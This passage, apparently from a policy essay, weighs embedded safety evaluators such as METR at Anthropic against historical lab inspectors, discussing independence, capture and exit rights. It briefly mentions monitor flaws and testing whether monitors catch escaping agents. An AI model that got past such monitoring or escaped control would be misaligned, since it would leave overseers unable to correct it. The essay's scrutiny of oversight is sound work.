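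**Permission to start.** A laboratory often needs a licence or a committee's approval before it can work with dangerous materials. An American AI company needs no comparable permission to start a training run, although laws in California and Illinois do get information to outsiders. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a new Illinois law, SB 315, requires an annual independent audit, according to Charnock and colleagues.

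The finding about presence probably applies best to AI developers, at least when it comes to getting information. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by working with the live system, much as the health physicists found misplaced needles by being in the room. Short visits with approved contacts are less likely to reveal such problems.

It is much less clear that having safety staff present will win the same cooperation. The health physicists earned goodwill by carting away waste, which made laboratories safer and more convenient. Favours like this rarely make a laboratory's experiments more powerful. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI may be Goodfire's help with debugging training runs, which could reveal dangerous behaviour but could also help the company build a more capable model sooner.

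For AI developers, the evidence about safety representatives is mainly a warning. A safety researcher on a capability team depends on the team's manager for chips, promotion and interesting work, so they may find it easy to correct small faults but hard to oppose the project itself. Developers could easily copy Minnesota's practice of having people inspect a laboratory other than their own. A researcher working on one model could review the safety tests of another, although both teams would still have the same chief executive.

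Independence matters at least as much here as in a laboratory, because a company can usually end an arrangement that it entered voluntarily. The six METR staff at Anthropic have an employer and colleagues outside the company, and similar outside ties seemed to protect the Army's mental health specialists. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees, and an outside employer offers less protection if it has close ties to the company too.

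### Influence or cover

Safety researchers disagree about whether they should work inside AI companies. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in January 2025 that even a company that mostly ignores the danger might have about ten employees working on it, who could introduce protections that took few resources and did not get in their colleagues' way. On this view, a researcher who refuses on principle to join such a company leaves it with fewer people to do this work.

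In July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, including safety jobs, because of how the company had behaved. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives", while Hubinger, another Anthropic employee, chose that month to stay despite thinking that the danger was severe.

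The same disagreement now extends to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, since evaluators can find weaknesses before these cause an incident. Gyges replies that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges says that even suggesting an embedded METR would be a meaningful check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research strongly supports embedding but concedes that it "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

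Gyges is right that METR can't control Anthropic, and Amodei's comparison with resident bank examiners is misleading in that respect, because bank supervisors have legal authority. METR's work is still valuable, because without it outsiders would not know that Anthropic had arguably crossed its own threshold. But politicians and customers may hear "independent evaluators" and assume that somebody could have stopped the model. Evaluators can reduce this danger by describing their limits prominently, which Apollo negotiated the right to do.

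The strength of the objection that safety staff help capability work depends more on their task than on where they work. Testing whether a monitor catches escaping agents gives the company little that would make its next model more capable, while finding out why a training run keeps failing may help a great deal. Goodfire's assignment is the hardest to judge, because the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

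Evaluators without a veto have one other power, which is to leave and explain why. METR's departure would embarrass a company that had advertised its presence, and the company might fix a fault to avoid that. This works only if the evaluators can afford to leave and their contract lets them speak afterwards. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could reassure nervous companies by letting a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings, but such a clause would give the power to leave quietly to the company instead.
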